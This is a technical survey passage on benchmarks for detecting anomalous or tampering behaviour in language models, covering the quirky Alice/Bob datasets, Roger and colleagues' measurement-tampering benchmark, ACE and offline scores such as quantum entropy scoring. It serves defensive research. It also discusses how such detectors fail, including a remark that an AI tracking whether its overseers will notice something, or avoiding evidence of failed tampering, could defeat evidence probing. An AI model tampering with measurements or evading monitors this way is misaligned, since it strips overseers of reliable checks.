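Sorting questions by difficulty can create other, unintended differences between the easy and hard sets. Population asks whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, and its difficulty measure is also based on the number of inhabitants. The easiest quarter contains the largest cities, where the answer is always yes, and the hardest quarter contains the smallest, where it is always no. Johnston and colleagues found that the correct answer was "true" for 100 per cent of the easy Alice prompts they checked and 0 per cent of the Alice test prompts.

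SciQ, a set of science questions with a supporting passage, has nearly the same problem. Over 99 per cent of the easy questions have the answer "true", and over 99 per cent of the hard test questions have the answer "false". The likely cause is the use of Pythia's loss to measure difficulty. If the Pythia models tend to predict "yes" whatever the question, then every question with the answer "yes" will look easy.

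Mallen and colleagues left Population out of their anomaly detection results because the easy subset had only one label. Johnston and colleagues kept both datasets to see how detectors would perform under the shift, which they noted was extreme and unintended.

A shift like this could reverse the ranking, as in the bottom row of the worked example. Bob's faulty rule for SciQ is to say yes if the proposed answer appears in the passage. On the hard questions where Alice and Bob disagree, Alice's answer is nearly always "false", so Bob's is "true", which is also the answer to nearly every trusted question. In this respect, the anomalous prompts look more like the trusted data than the normal prompts do.

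EleutherAI's results fit this account for SciQ but not for Population, even though Population's labels flip in the same way. In Population, Bob says yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries, so whenever he and Alice disagree about a small city, his answer again matches the trusted answers. The table gives the AUROC on these disagreements for Mistral 7B, with scores combined across layers.

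| Detector, applied to activations | SciQ | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.419 | 1.000 |
| Mahalanobis distance, main directions of variation only | 0.195 | 0.989 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.296 | 0.997 |

All three detectors ranked normal prompts as more suspicious than anomalous ones on SciQ, but they were nearly perfect on Population. Johnston and colleagues' averages over all detectors and test questions show the same contrast, at 0.524 for SciQ and 0.909 for Population. So completely reversing the labels isn't enough to make a detector fail, and it can't fully explain the SciQ results.

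The plots for Population suggest why that dataset is easier. At layer 16, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice's prompts from Bob's, while a different direction separated the trusted prompts from the normal test prompts. This is like the middle row of the worked example, but the anomaly is much bigger, so the sideways movement outweighs both the shift and any movement back towards the trusted answers.

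Detection is usually good when the average Alice and Bob vectors lie far apart. Johnston and colleagues found SciQ to be a notable exception, and they think the label shift may have contributed to the poor detection there. The Alice and Bob activations did differ on SciQ, but comparing them with the trusted data ranked them in the wrong order. On the same SciQ disagreements, an offline score that also used the unlabelled test prompts reached 0.881.

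Rankings can also reverse without an extreme label shift. On Sentiment, whose labels shift far less than SciQ's, EleutherAI applied the Mahalanobis distance to estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer, and got an AUROC of 0.240 on disagreements. Balancing SciQ's labels and running the detectors again would test whether label shift explains the reversal there.

Builders can easily avoid the problem. For datasets that measure difficulty by a model's loss, they can select the easiest and hardest quarters of the "true" questions and of the "false" questions separately. For Population, they could measure difficulty by how close a city's population is to 30,000. A village of 200 people and a city of five million would then both be easy, and a town of 29,000 would be hard.

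### Scores from tests without a shift

Keenan and colleagues also tested functional attribution on a quirky addition model, with only Alice's prompts in the trusted set, and got an AUROC of 1.0. This is higher than the averages on EleutherAI's split, but the task was easier because the test sums were no harder than the trusted ones and the only names were Alice and Bob. The result also covers only prompts that the model answered correctly, and it comes from an offline version of the method that uses the whole test batch.

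Addition is an easy dataset even with the shift and the extra names. On EleutherAI's split, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations also reached 1.000 when combined across layers. Functional attribution's perfect score is good evidence that the method can detect something other than a backdoor, which is what Keenan and colleagues wanted to find out. It doesn't show how well the method would work on a dataset where the shift makes anomalies harder to detect.

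Two other results from Keenan and colleagues suggest that functional attribution may be sensitive to a shift. In a plot of the addition results, the prompts grouped first by whether the model answered True or False, and only within those groups by character. If all the trusted answers were True and all the normal test answers False, as in Population, the more prominent grouping would reflect this harmless difference. In an image experiment, they gave photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained on everyday objects, and the photographs formed their own clusters far from the other images. This is a sign that the method is general, as they say, but the same sensitivity could produce false alarms in a benchmark whose normal test inputs are also unfamiliar.

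Their main results on language-model backdoors also come from a test without a shift, because the normal test prompts come from the same source as the trusted prompts. Functional attribution succeeded on the software-engineer backdoor, which shows that it can find a subtle trigger among familiar kinds of prompt, but this test doesn't show whether it can do so among unfamiliar ones.

### When flagging everything new is good enough

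A test without a shift is sometimes appropriate. It suits a setting where people can verify any single case with enough effort and have built a trusted set that covers nearly everything the system will meet. Harmless inputs from outside that set are then rare, and flagging one leads to only one extra check. These checks may be worthwhile if the aim is to catch a rare but disastrous failure. A detector that flags all novel inputs would then be sufficient, and a benchmark could suitably draw its normal test inputs from the trusted source.

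The argument fails when the trusted data cover only easy cases. If half of the questions people ask are harder than anything in the trusted set, a detector that flags all novelty will flag half of them. Those questions were missing from the trusted set because people couldn't check the answers, so they would learn nothing from each alarm. They would have to stop using the model on the questions where they most need it.

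Broad trusted data can also make anomalies harder to distinguish from normal examples. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this for ordinary anomaly detection on images. On ten-class datasets such as CIFAR-10, they treated each class in turn as anomalous and the other nine as normal. The normal test images came from the same nine classes as the training images, so there was no deliberate shift between the two. They used three standard detectors, including the local outlier factor.

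On the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 43 per cent of cases on average, compared with only 3 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, which contains simple pictures of clothing. The difference is consistent with how much the classes overlap in each dataset. Ascárate and colleagues found that, on average, 76 per cent of an image's nearest neighbours in CIFAR-10 belonged to a different class, compared with 24 per cent in Fashion-MNIST. When an anomalous class lies in the middle of a broad mixture of normal images, its members can easily be closer to normal images than the more unusual normal images are to one another.

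Ascárate and colleagues object to fixing a reversed ranking by reversing the score, because the right direction depends on which class is anomalous, and a user doesn't know that in advance. The quirky datasets have the same problem. Reversing the Mahalanobis score would help with the SciQ disagreements but ruin the result on Population. The benchmark's builder knows the labels and could choose the better direction for each dataset, but the result wouldn't show how well the detector would perform in use.

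These experiments used pixels and the compressed codes of a small image model, so the percentages don't apply to language model activations. But benchmark builders can run the same check on those activations before trusting an AUROC. They can measure how often the nearest neighbours of an anomalous input are normal inputs, and report this alongside the score.

### Reporting results with and without the shift

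A single AUROC from a shifted test is hard to interpret. A poor score might mean the detector can't recognise the anomalous process at all, or that it can but doesn't separate that process from the harmless changes. To tell these apart, a benchmark should report results with and without the shift, and on a control that contains no anomalies. The quirky datasets need three comparisons for this, all using the same fitted detector. The last column gives the AUROC each would have in the worked example.

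| Comparison | What it measures | AUROC in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy Alice prompts and easy Bob prompts | Detection without a shift | 0.82 |
| Hard Alice prompts and hard Bob prompts | Detection with a shift | 0.66 |
| Easy Alice prompts and hard Alice prompts | The detector's response to the shift alone | 0.95 |

EleutherAI's split already contains easy Alice prompts that were not used for fitting, as well as easy Bob prompts, so the extra comparisons would need no new data.

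The control shows whether the detector responds to the shift. In the example, the detector separates hard normal questions from easy ones much better than it separates anomalies from normal inputs, so it mainly detects hard questions, which wouldn't be apparent from the 0.66 alone. A control near 0.5 would mean that the detector barely responds to the shift, and a good score on the shifted test would then be weak evidence that it can handle harmless novelty. The evidence is strongest when the control is far from 0.5 and the AUROC on the shifted test is high, because the detector has then found the anomalies despite responding to the change in difficulty.

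The benchmark should never compare hard Bob prompts with easy Alice prompts. In the example, that comparison would give an AUROC of 0.98, mostly because the prompts differ in difficulty.

Training an ordinary classifier on labeled activations to tell the trusted prompts from the normal test prompts would also help. It would probably find a shift in the activations that the detector's own score might miss. Because each activation vector has thousands of entries, the classifier will often succeed even when the shift is small, so its success is weak evidence of the shift's size. A failure is more informative, since it suggests that the test data hardly differ from the trusted data at that layer.

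If more runs are possible, the builder can change one thing at a time. Testing easy questions with new names would isolate the effect of the names, and testing hard questions with the old names would isolate the effect of difficulty. Repeating the second test with balanced labels would show how much of the difficulty effect came from the answers. EleutherAI's split changes names and difficulty together, and on SciQ and Population it also changes the mix of answers, so a low score on those two datasets could have several causes.

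## Deciding whether the detector may learn from anomalies

A detector that has only trusted data can't distinguish the departures from that data that matter from those that don't, as the two-dimensional example in the previous section showed. Untrusted data can help, because the anomalies in it may form a cluster or leave other traces. A benchmark therefore must specify which data its detectors may learn from before scoring.

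### Levels of access

| Access | What the detector may learn from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted data only | Normal inputs | Mahalanobis distance fitted on Alice's easy prompts |
| Unlabelled pool | Trusted data and an unsorted mixture of normal and anomalous inputs | Scores that compare the pool's covariance with that of the trusted data |
| Pool with indirect evidence | The same mixture, with imperfect signs of which inputs are suspect | Tampering detectors that use disagreements between measurements |
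| Artificial or few labelled anomalies | Bad examples made for the purpose, or a handful of verified ones | A probe trained on common misconceptions |
| Full labels | The true label of every training input | A supervised probe, used as a ceiling |

Moving down the table doesn't always make the task easier, because a labeled artificial anomaly can help the detector less than an unlabeled real one if the artificial anomaly has little in common with the anomalies in the test set.

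A supervised probe trained on full labels is useful as a ceiling, because its score shows how much the model's activations reveal about the anomaly. If the probe does badly, an unsupervised detector's poor score may be due more to the model than to the detector. But nobody would have these labels in deployment, so the probe isn't a fair comparison for unsupervised detectors.

A detector's access to untrusted data is easy to understate. In their tampering benchmark, Roger and colleagues fitted one probe only to trusted data, but they attached it to a model they had already fine-tuned on the untrusted data. The probe belongs with the detectors that use a pool of untrusted data, because that data shaped the activations it takes as input.

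### The four tampering datasets

Their benchmark is the fullest test of detectors that are given a pool of untrusted examples with indirect evidence. Each untrusted example includes measurements, which may be wrong, but not the true answer. In the diamond programs, the measurements are the three print statements. In the stories, they are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records. In the programming problems of the function correctness dataset, they are test results.

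In the fourth dataset, text properties, each input contains a text and a list of conditions, such as "technical tone", each with changes to make to the text if it holds. The task is to determine whether the last condition holds. If it does, a language model adds joy, confident predictions and a film reference to the text. GPT-4 then checks whether the rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference, and its three answers are the measurements. An example is a fake positive if the last condition doesn't hold but earlier conditions trigger changes that produce all three properties.

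The next table shows the composition of the datasets, with counts calculated from the published percentages. Its second-to-last column gives fake positives as a share of untrusted positives, which are the untrusted training examples whose measurements all indicate success.

| Dataset | Trusted, training | Fake positives, training | Real positives, training | Fake share of untrusted positives | Fake positives in validation set |
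|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | 5,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Stories | about 420 | about 500 | about 610 | 45% | 13% |
| Text properties | about 1,330 | about 110 | about 1,060 | 9% | 21% |
| Function correctness | about 11,400 | about 5,100 | about 40,900 | 11% | 40% |

The diamond data have 20,000 untrusted training examples. Besides the real and fake positives, there are 7,000 examples where all three measurements indicate failure and 3,000 where the measurements disagree, split equally between the six possible patterns. The builders chose these proportions by generating many programs and keeping more of the types they wanted.

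In every dataset except the stories, fake positives are far more common in the validation set than in the pool. This makes the AUROC estimate less noisy without inflating it, because AUROC doesn't depend on how many real and fake positives there are. But the share of fake positives in the pool can change the result, because the techniques learn from the pool.

### What each technique learns from

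Every technique except the simplest baseline starts from a measurement predictor, a language model that Roger and colleagues fine-tuned on the trusted and untrusted data to predict each measurement and whether all of them indicate success. The table shows what each technique then uses.

| Technique | Untrusted examples it uses | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on trusted data | None | To predict whether all measurements report success |
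| Fine-tuning on all measurements | All | The measurement predictor itself, with no further step |
| Probe on trusted data | None beyond those behind the predictor | To predict whether all measurements report success |
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Those with inconsistent measurements | To tell them from trusted examples |
| Dirtiness probing | Untrusted positives | To tell them from trusted positives |
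| Probing after concept erasure | All, to find a direction to remove | To predict success on trusted data without that direction |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | All, but with one label withheld from the untrusted positives | To predict the measurements |

The top three rows are baselines. On trusted data, "all measurements report success" and "the diamond is there" are true of the same examples, so a model trained only on that data may learn either. The first and third rows rely on the model learning whether the diamond is there. The second row also trains the model to predict success for fake positives, so it can separate them from real ones only if the model is less confident about them.

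Probing for evidence of tampering uses failed tampering attempts. If the shine measurement indicates a diamond but the hardness measurement doesn't, something has probably interfered with one of them. Researchers train the probe to recognise such cases, hoping that successful tampering looks similar inside the model. The probe's own training examples include no fake positives.

Dirtiness probing trains a probe to separate trusted from untrusted positives, and it does not require measurements to disagree. Most untrusted positives are real and differ from trusted ones mainly in being harder. Fake positives may differ more, in which case the probe will be most confident in classifying them as untrusted.

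Probing after concept erasure averages the activations of untrusted positives and of the other untrusted examples, then removes the direction joining the two averages. That direction should mostly encode what the measurements will be. A probe trained on the trusted data must then use something else that predicts success, which may be whether the diamond is present.

Exclusion fine-tuning continues to train the whole model on the individual measurements, but omits the label that all measurements succeeded for untrusted positives, where that label could be mistaken for the truth. This reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the diamond data. Leaving untrusted positives out of this stage entirely gave 0.90, so Roger and colleagues doubt that their explanation of the method accounts for its success.

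### How the techniques ranked

On the diamond programs, the last four techniques in the table all beat the simple baselines. In the runs whose scores Roger and colleagues give in their text, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and dirtiness probing scored 0.91. Probing after concept erasure had a higher average than exclusion fine-tuning but seemed less robust across eight variants of the dataset, each missing a different quarter of the hard action templates.

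Probing for evidence of tampering was also best on the stories, though far from perfect. Dirtiness probing and probing after concept erasure did somewhat worse but beat the baselines. Exclusion fine-tuning failed. Some probes trained on trusted data scored well below 0.5, so what they had learned from the simple trusted stories made their predictions worse than chance on the harder ones.

Evidence probing and dirtiness probing beat both chance and the simple baselines on text properties. On function correctness, however, the simple baselines beat exclusion fine-tuning and all the probing techniques.

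One likely reason is that disagreement between test results isn't evidence of tampering. A function with an ordinary bug often passes some tests and fails others, and 45 per cent of the untrusted programs do this, so a probe trained on them may learn to recognise ordinary bugs. This can't be the whole explanation, because measurements can also disagree by chance in text properties, where evidence probing still beat the baselines.

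The ceilings suggest another reason. A supervised probe was nearly perfect on the stories, so the activations contained the information and the unsupervised techniques failed to extract all of it. On function correctness, even training on the true labels gave low scores. Roger and colleagues attribute the low scores there mainly to the model being poor at predicting the test results. But the supervised probe was well ahead of every other technique, so the weak model doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

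It is less clear how close the techniques came to the ceiling on the diamond programs. In their account of the results, Roger and colleagues write that no technique comes close to the supervised probe, but in their summary of the same results they write that four do. The ceiling also doesn't isolate the benefit of labels. For the diamond data, the supervised training set was 40 per cent fake positives, against 10 per cent of the ordinary untrusted set, so the supervised probe had a higher proportion of anomalies to learn from as well as the labels. It also worked better at a learning rate 16 times the usual one for probes, so a low ceiling may just mean that nobody tuned the supervised probe properly.

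Roger and colleagues used the true labels to choose which techniques to present in the main paper, so the labels had some influence on the comparison. Any benchmark used to develop new methods will leak a little information in this way. A final dataset that nobody has used for development would limit this effect.

### When evidence of tampering misleads

The quality of the indirect evidence can matter more than the amount. In one variant of the stories, Roger and colleagues added to each input a passage stating whether the measurements would be inconsistent and whether the auditor would find signs of tampering. The passage made the evidence very easy to predict, and probing for evidence of tampering stopped working.

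The auditor finds nothing wrong in a fake positive, so a probe that learns to predict whether the auditor will find evidence labels it clean. The probe has learned its training task perfectly, but that task no longer matches the detector's purpose. An AI that habitually works out whether its overseers will notice something could cause the same failure without any added passage.

Training the entire original language model on the evidence task worked much better, with some versions reaching AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95. Roger and colleagues suspect that learning to predict the untrusted measurements makes a model attend to whether the auditor will find evidence. If they are right, more training on the pool made detection worse by making the wrong feature more prominent.

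On the diamonds and text properties, training the entire model did worse than training a probe on the measurement predictor, so training the entire model is not always better.

The choice of clean examples matters too. Trusted examples are easier than inconsistent ones, so a probe might separate the two groups by difficulty. Adding untrusted examples whose measurements all report failure to the clean group should discourage this. It worked about as well as the standard method on diamonds, but not on the stories. Adding the untrusted positives to the clean group unsurprisingly did not work, since it labels every fake positive as clean.

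### How the share of fake positives changes the order

Roger and colleagues also varied the proportions of real and fake positives in the diamond data. Evidence probing and dirtiness probing stayed accurate across the whole range, but probing after concept erasure beat both when fake positives were common relative to real ones. A benchmark with a single fixed proportion would have missed this change in ranking.

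A simple calculation suggests why concept erasure gains. Suppose that the activations shift by a vector a when the diamond is there and by a vector b when all measurements report success, and that a and b are perpendicular and have length 1. Let π be the fake share of the untrusted positives. All the untrusted positives have the shift b, but only the real ones, a share 1 − π, also have the shift a. The other untrusted examples have neither shift. The difference between the two averages, which is the direction the technique removes, is therefore

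d = (1 − π)a + b.

Within the plane of a and b, only one direction is perpendicular to d, namely

w = a − (1 − π)b.

The probe must now learn from trusted data along w. Trusted positives differ from trusted negatives by a + b, and w · (a + b) = π. Dividing by the length of w gives the size of the difference that remains:

π / √(1 + (1 − π)²).

This is about 0.16 at π = 0.2, the share in the standard diamond data, and about 0.45 at π = 0.5. It is zero without any fake positives, because the technique then removes the only difference between trusted positives and trusted negatives, leaving the probe nothing to learn from. Real activations are noisy and have many more directions, so a small remaining difference is easily lost.

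The calculation doesn't predict the order on other datasets. Fake positives make up about 45 per cent of the untrusted positives in the stories, and evidence probing still came first there.

Dirtiness probing depends less on the share. Let r(x) and f(x) be the densities of real and fake positives at the point x, meaning how common each is there. If real untrusted positives had the same distribution as trusted ones, the ideal probe would rank examples by

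((1 − π)r(x) + πf(x)) / r(x) = (1 − π) + πf(x)/r(x).

For any π above zero, this ranks the examples in the same order as f(x)/r(x), the best possible order for telling fakes from real positives. A smaller share of fakes makes the pattern harder to learn from a limited sample but doesn't change the ideal ranking. When the real untrusted positives are harder than the trusted ones, this no longer holds exactly, and with very few fakes the probe may mostly learn to detect difficulty.

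Evidence probing should depend least on the share, because its own training examples contain no fake positives. The share can affect it only through the underlying measurement predictor. Evidence probing does, however, need examples of failed tampering.

A user doesn't know the true share of anomalies in advance, so Roger and colleagues recommend techniques that do well over the whole range, or a combination of techniques with different strengths, such as evidence probing and concept erasure. A benchmark can help by including results at several shares, as well as for a pool with no anomalies, which would show whether the detector benefits from the anomalies themselves or only from seeing harder normal examples.

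### Why supply tampered examples without labels?

Roger and colleagues defend giving a detector thousands of the anomalies it has to find. Their detectors are meant to stop an AI's training from systematically rewarding tampering. Some tampering during training is tolerable in that setting, provided the detector eventually learns from it and the overseers can then drive the rate to zero. The untrusted examples accumulate as training goes on, so the detector might as well use them.

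They give two reasons for withholding the labels. First, labeling a fake positive requires an extra check, such as close human inspection, and they want techniques that still work when tampering fools that check too. Second, people may be unable to construct convincing fake positives in a setting they understand well enough to know the truth. Both reasons are weaker for examples in which only some measurements are false, which they left out of the trusted data mainly for simplicity.

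The argument doesn't cover an AI whose first bad action is a catastrophe. In that setting there are no earlier cases to learn from, so a benchmark for it should let the detector train only on trusted data, or at most also on anomalies of a clearly different kind.

Even if a detector could realistically have a pool of anomalies to learn from, its examples may be unrealistic. An AI under training has an incentive to avoid leaving evidence of tampering, so failed attempts may become rare while successful ones remain. Evidence probing would then lose its training examples. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the AI to tamper in a safer environment. Either would help, but the detector would then learn from artificial anomalies, and a benchmark should report this with the detector's score.

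The eight variants of the diamond data can also test whether a detector that learns from a pool can catch anything new, because each variant leaves out a quarter of the hard action templates. Roger and colleagues tested the detectors on programs whose hard actions came only from the missing templates, and the scores were similar to those on programs with familiar templates. This is good evidence that the detectors had learned more than the specific templates they had seen.

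But the same people wrote the familiar and unfamiliar templates for the same kind of program, so the templates may share patterns that real tampering would lack. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the results barely changed. They take this as a hint that the models mostly find patterns in the generated data that don't depend on knowing Python. In a stricter test, one team would write the tampering in the pool and another would write the tampering in the test set.

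### Whether the ranking held in later work

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran part of the benchmark in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* to test a new technique, ACE. ACE gets the trusted labels and the untrusted inputs, but not the untrusted measurements, so it has an unlabelled pool without the indirect evidence those measurements would provide.

1. Train two classifiers to predict the trusted labels. On this data, "the diamond is there" and "the measurements report success" are the same label.
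2. Find the untrusted examples on which the first classifier is most inclined to answer no and the second to answer yes.
3. Train both to give those opposite answers more confidently, while they continue to fit the trusted data.
4. Use the first classifier as the detector. Tampering produces false successes, so where the two labels differ, the diamond is missing and the measurements report success.

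Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with evidence probing and two simple baselines on the diamonds and stories, using eight random seeds. Evidence probing again had the highest AUROC on both, with 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE was within 0.01 of evidence probing on the diamonds. It was further behind on the stories, but well ahead of the baselines.

The top ranking therefore held, but the confirmation is limited because Daniels and colleagues didn't rerun dirtiness probing, concept erasure or exclusion fine-tuning, and they left out text properties and function correctness. Their results aren't evidence about the dataset where the simple baselines had won.

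The scores themselves did not replicate. Daniels and colleagues give the original results for evidence probing as 0.95 on diamonds and 0.86 on stories. On the stories, nominally the same technique scored about 0.96 in their work, which means the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 14 to about 4 per cent. They suspect that small differences in the measurement predictor caused the change, such as its random starting weights and the order of the training data, and warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly. A new technique that scored 0.90 on the stories would beat the old figure but not the new one, so anyone who proposes a technique has to rerun the competitors on the same measurement predictor.

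ACE's result shows that a pool can be nearly as useful without measurements as with them, at least on the diamonds. This matters if an AI is competent enough that its failed attempts leave no trace. But ACE also requires a minimum for how often the two labels differ in the pool. Daniels and colleagues set it to 10 per cent, which was about the actual share of fake positives. On other datasets, ACE did poorly when the minimum was above the true rate. Daniels and colleagues propose a way to estimate the rate from unlabelled data, though they chose its cut-off with knowledge of the true answers. A benchmark should count a good guess about the share of anomalies as part of a detector's access.

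### Labelled anomalies of a different kind

The misconception probe has nearly the opposite access, since it is trained on labeled data that contains no real anomalies. EleutherAI automatically generated sets of common misconceptions and correct statements, trained a probe to distinguish a model's activations on the two sets, and used the probe's output as the anomaly score on the quirky datasets. The idea came from a probe that researchers at Anthropic had used to detect deliberately backdoored models. Johnston and colleagues chose misconceptions instead of deception because Bob makes mistakes rather than lying.

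The probe averaged 0.642 on the quirky Mistral models. Detectors fitted only to activations or related features of the trusted prompts averaged between 0.816 and 0.852, so training on the wrong anomalies worked less well here than training on none. The probe was also much less effective than the Anthropic probe had been in its own setting.

The probe's scores varied widely around the average. It reached 0.912 on Population and 0.842 on Hemisphere, a dataset about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 0.523 on Sentiment and 0.408 on addition. Part of the reason may be that false beliefs about cities are closer to common misconceptions than wrong sums are. That can't be the full explanation, because the probe scored only 0.605 on SciQ, which also asks about facts.

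It is also unclear whether the probe detects mistakes. A detector of false answers should not be able to tell Bob from Alice when his rule gives the correct answer. But the average AUROC was about the same on questions where the two agree (0.629) as on those where they disagree (0.639), so the probe was probably responding to something else about Bob's prompts.

This is a reason to be cautious about training a detector on artificial tampering, but not a decisive one. Partial tampering written by people would resemble real tampering more closely than a list of misconceptions resembles Bob's arithmetic. A builder can check whether the resemblance is close enough by training the detector on tampering produced one way and testing it on tampering produced another way.

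## Scoring inputs one at a time or as a batch

It takes time to collect a pool of unlabelled inputs, and not every user of a detector can wait. Benchmarks therefore test both online detection, which scores each input alone, and offline detection, which also draws on a collected batch. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "online" often describes a model that keeps learning as data arrive. Here, an online detector stays fixed after fitting.)

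### What the two settings stand for

The online setting represents the problem of catching a serious failure the first time it happens. For example, if an AI agent is about to run a command that would delete a company's backups, an alarm is useful only before the command runs.

The offline setting represents reviewing data that has already been collected. A developer might look through a week of stored conversations, or discard suspicious episodes before training a model on the rest. Johnston and colleagues compare it to a situation where developers are content to reduce bad behaviour gradually, by collecting cases as they arise and using them to improve the detector.

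Good offline performance is only weak evidence that a method will work online. Even a large batch of earlier inputs may not help much, because most offline scoring methods look for what several anomalies have in common, and when the first anomaly arrives there are no others to compare it with.

### Whether the batch is also the test set

In one offline design, the batch is the test set. The detector learns from all the unlabeled test inputs and then scores those same inputs, as in a review of a finished log. An input's score depends on what else is in the batch, so the same prompt may rank as suspicious in one batch and normal in another. A single extreme input can also create its own direction of high variance. In a batch of 1,000, a harmless outlier 30 standard deviations from the mean raises the variance along that direction from 1 to about 1.9.

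In the other design, the detector learns from a separate collection and then scores new inputs one at a time. A company might refit its detector every night on the day's traffic and use it the next morning. The detector can flag an anomaly immediately, but this works only if later anomalies resemble those in the collection it learned from. In the tampering benchmark by Roger and colleagues, for example, detectors learn from one set of untrusted examples and then score another.

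EleutherAI describes its offline tests inconsistently. In its first report, EleutherAI gave the offline detectors the trusted set and the test set, with labels showing only which set each prompt came from. Johnston and colleagues describe the same design. But EleutherAI's second report describes offline detectors as having access to easy normal and easy quirky examples during training. EleutherAI had indeed set such prompts aside.

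If the batch is the test set, the detector can learn how the model processes hard questions and new names, whereas with a pool of easy prompts it would have to apply what it learned there to questions and names it hasn't seen. The batch was probably the test set, because the second report introduced the results for Llama 3.1 8B, and Johnston and colleagues later published Llama results using the test set as the batch. Anyone comparing a new detector with these results can check this first in the code linked from *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*.

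Keenan and colleagues also use the test set as the batch, so there is little evidence about how any of these detectors would perform if a user refitted them overnight and applied them to new inputs.

### The quantum entropy score

Outliers that are hard to recognise one at a time can still change the statistics of a whole batch. If a tenth of the points all lie slightly to one side, no single point stands out, but the batch varies more than it should in that direction. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) designed a score for this situation in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) adapted it in *SPECTRE* to find poisoned training images, and EleutherAI adapted their version to mechanistic anomaly detection.

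The calculation has four steps.

1. Whiten the batch using the trusted mean μ and covariance Σ. Each activation vector x becomes z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). The squared length of z is the squared Mahalanobis distance of x.
2. Compute the covariance C of the whitened batch. If the batch varied exactly as the trusted data do, C would be the identity matrix I, with a variance of 1 in every direction.
3. Find λ₁, the largest variance in any direction, and form the weighting matrix Q = exp( α(C − I) / (λ₁ − 1) ).
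4. Score each input by τ(x) = zᵀQz / Tr(Q), where Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries.

The matrix exponential in step 3 gives a direction with variance λ the weight exp( α(λ − 1) / (λ₁ − 1) ). The score is therefore a weighted average of squared deviations, with more weight on directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted data.

The setting α controls how uneven the weights are. At α = 0 every direction counts equally, and the score ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. As α grows without limit, only the direction with the most variance counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4.

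Suppose the vectors have two entries, and the whitened batch has a variance of 5 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Then λ₁ − 1 = 4, so the first axis gets a weight of e⁴, or about 54.6, and the second a weight of e⁰ = 1.

| Input | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Quantum entropy score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 9 | (1 × 9) / 55.6 ≈ 0.16 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | (54.6 × 4) / 55.6 ≈ 3.93 |

The Mahalanobis distance ranks (0, 3) as more suspicious than (2, 0) because (0, 3) lies further from the trusted mean. The quantum entropy score ranks (2, 0) as more suspicious because the batch has unusual variation only along the first axis, where (2, 0) deviates.

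The name comes from an entropy used in quantum physics, which is the method's only connection to quantum mechanics. The weights solve an optimisation problem that rewards both high variance and an even spread over directions, and the entropy measures how even the spread is.

Hayase and colleagues compared values of α by removing the highest-scoring images and counting the poisoned ones left behind. In one attack with 250 poisoned images, α = 4 left 30, compared with 69 for α = 0 and 97 for an infinite α. α = 4 was also best or tied for best on the two other attacks they tried.

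Their formula divides by λ₁ − 1, so the top direction always gets e⁴ times the weight of a direction with variance 1, whether its own variance is 5 or 1.05. A batch without anomalies still has a top direction, if only by chance, and the score emphasises it just as strongly. Dong and colleagues' original version doesn't have this division, so a direction with variance slightly above 1 gets only a little extra weight.

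### What SPECTRE assumed

Unlike EleutherAI, Hayase and colleagues had no trusted data. They wanted to clean a training set into which an attacker had slipped a few poisoned images. They estimated the mean and covariance of the clean images from the mixed data, using a robust method that limits the influence of a small group of outliers. This works only if the anomalies are rare. As Johnston and colleagues point out, the quirky tests provide trusted data and anomalies are common in them.

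The method depends on good whitening. In one attack with 125 poisoned images among about 5,000 clean ones of the same class, the method removed 51 poisoned images when it whitened with the ordinary covariance of the mixed data, and 124 when it used the robust estimate.

A trusted set supplies a clean covariance without robust estimation, but this covariance is a good substitute only if normal inputs in the batch vary in the same way as the trusted ones. If a quirky model's activations vary more on the hard test questions than on the easy trusted ones, the extra variance will look like the effect of an anomaly. Hayase and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the covariance from the batch.

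### Three other offline scores

The likelihood ratio compares two Gaussians, one fitted to the trusted data and one to the batch. An input is suspicious if it is much more probable under the batch's Gaussian. Taking logarithms, the score is

s(x) = ½( D_trusted(x)² − D_batch(x)² ) + a constant,

where the two D's are Mahalanobis distances from the trusted data and from the batch.

Suppose the variance of 5 in the worked example comes from a batch that is half normal inputs, centred on (0, 0), and half anomalous inputs, centred on (4, 0). The batch mean is then (2, 0). Without the constant, the input (0, 3) scores ½(9 − 9.8) = −0.4, and (2, 0) scores ½(4 − 0) = 2, so the likelihood ratio also ranks (2, 0) first. The second entry of each input cancels out because the batch and the trusted data are alike in that direction.

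This score is less useful when the batch is small. If the number of inputs in the batch, n, is no larger than the number of directions, then in general every input has the same squared distance from the batch's own mean, (n − 1)²/n. The second term is then the same for every input, so the score ranks inputs as the Mahalanobis distance does. Johnston and colleagues had little data relative to the number of dimensions, which may have limited what their likelihood ratio could gain from the batch.

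The Gaussian mixture model starts from the same two Gaussians. It assigns each test input partly to each Gaussian, according to how probable the input is under each, then refits both and repeats these steps until the Gaussians barely change. In the example, the second Gaussian should move from (2, 0) to (4, 0), where the anomalies are. However, the two Gaussians can end up fitting any two groups in the data. If activations differ more between the answers True and False than between Alice and Bob, one Gaussian may fit the True answers and the other the False answers.

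Keenan and colleagues' offline score uses the loss traces from functional attribution. It also uses UMAP, which places points in a few dimensions so that close neighbours stay close.

1. Correlate the traces of every pair of inputs, trusted and test.
2. Turn each correlation r into a distance, 1 − r.
3. Set the distance between any two inputs with the same predicted class to infinity, so that inputs don't count as similar merely because they share an answer.
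4. Arrange all the inputs on a map with UMAP.
5. Score each test input by its average distance on the map from the ten nearest trusted inputs.

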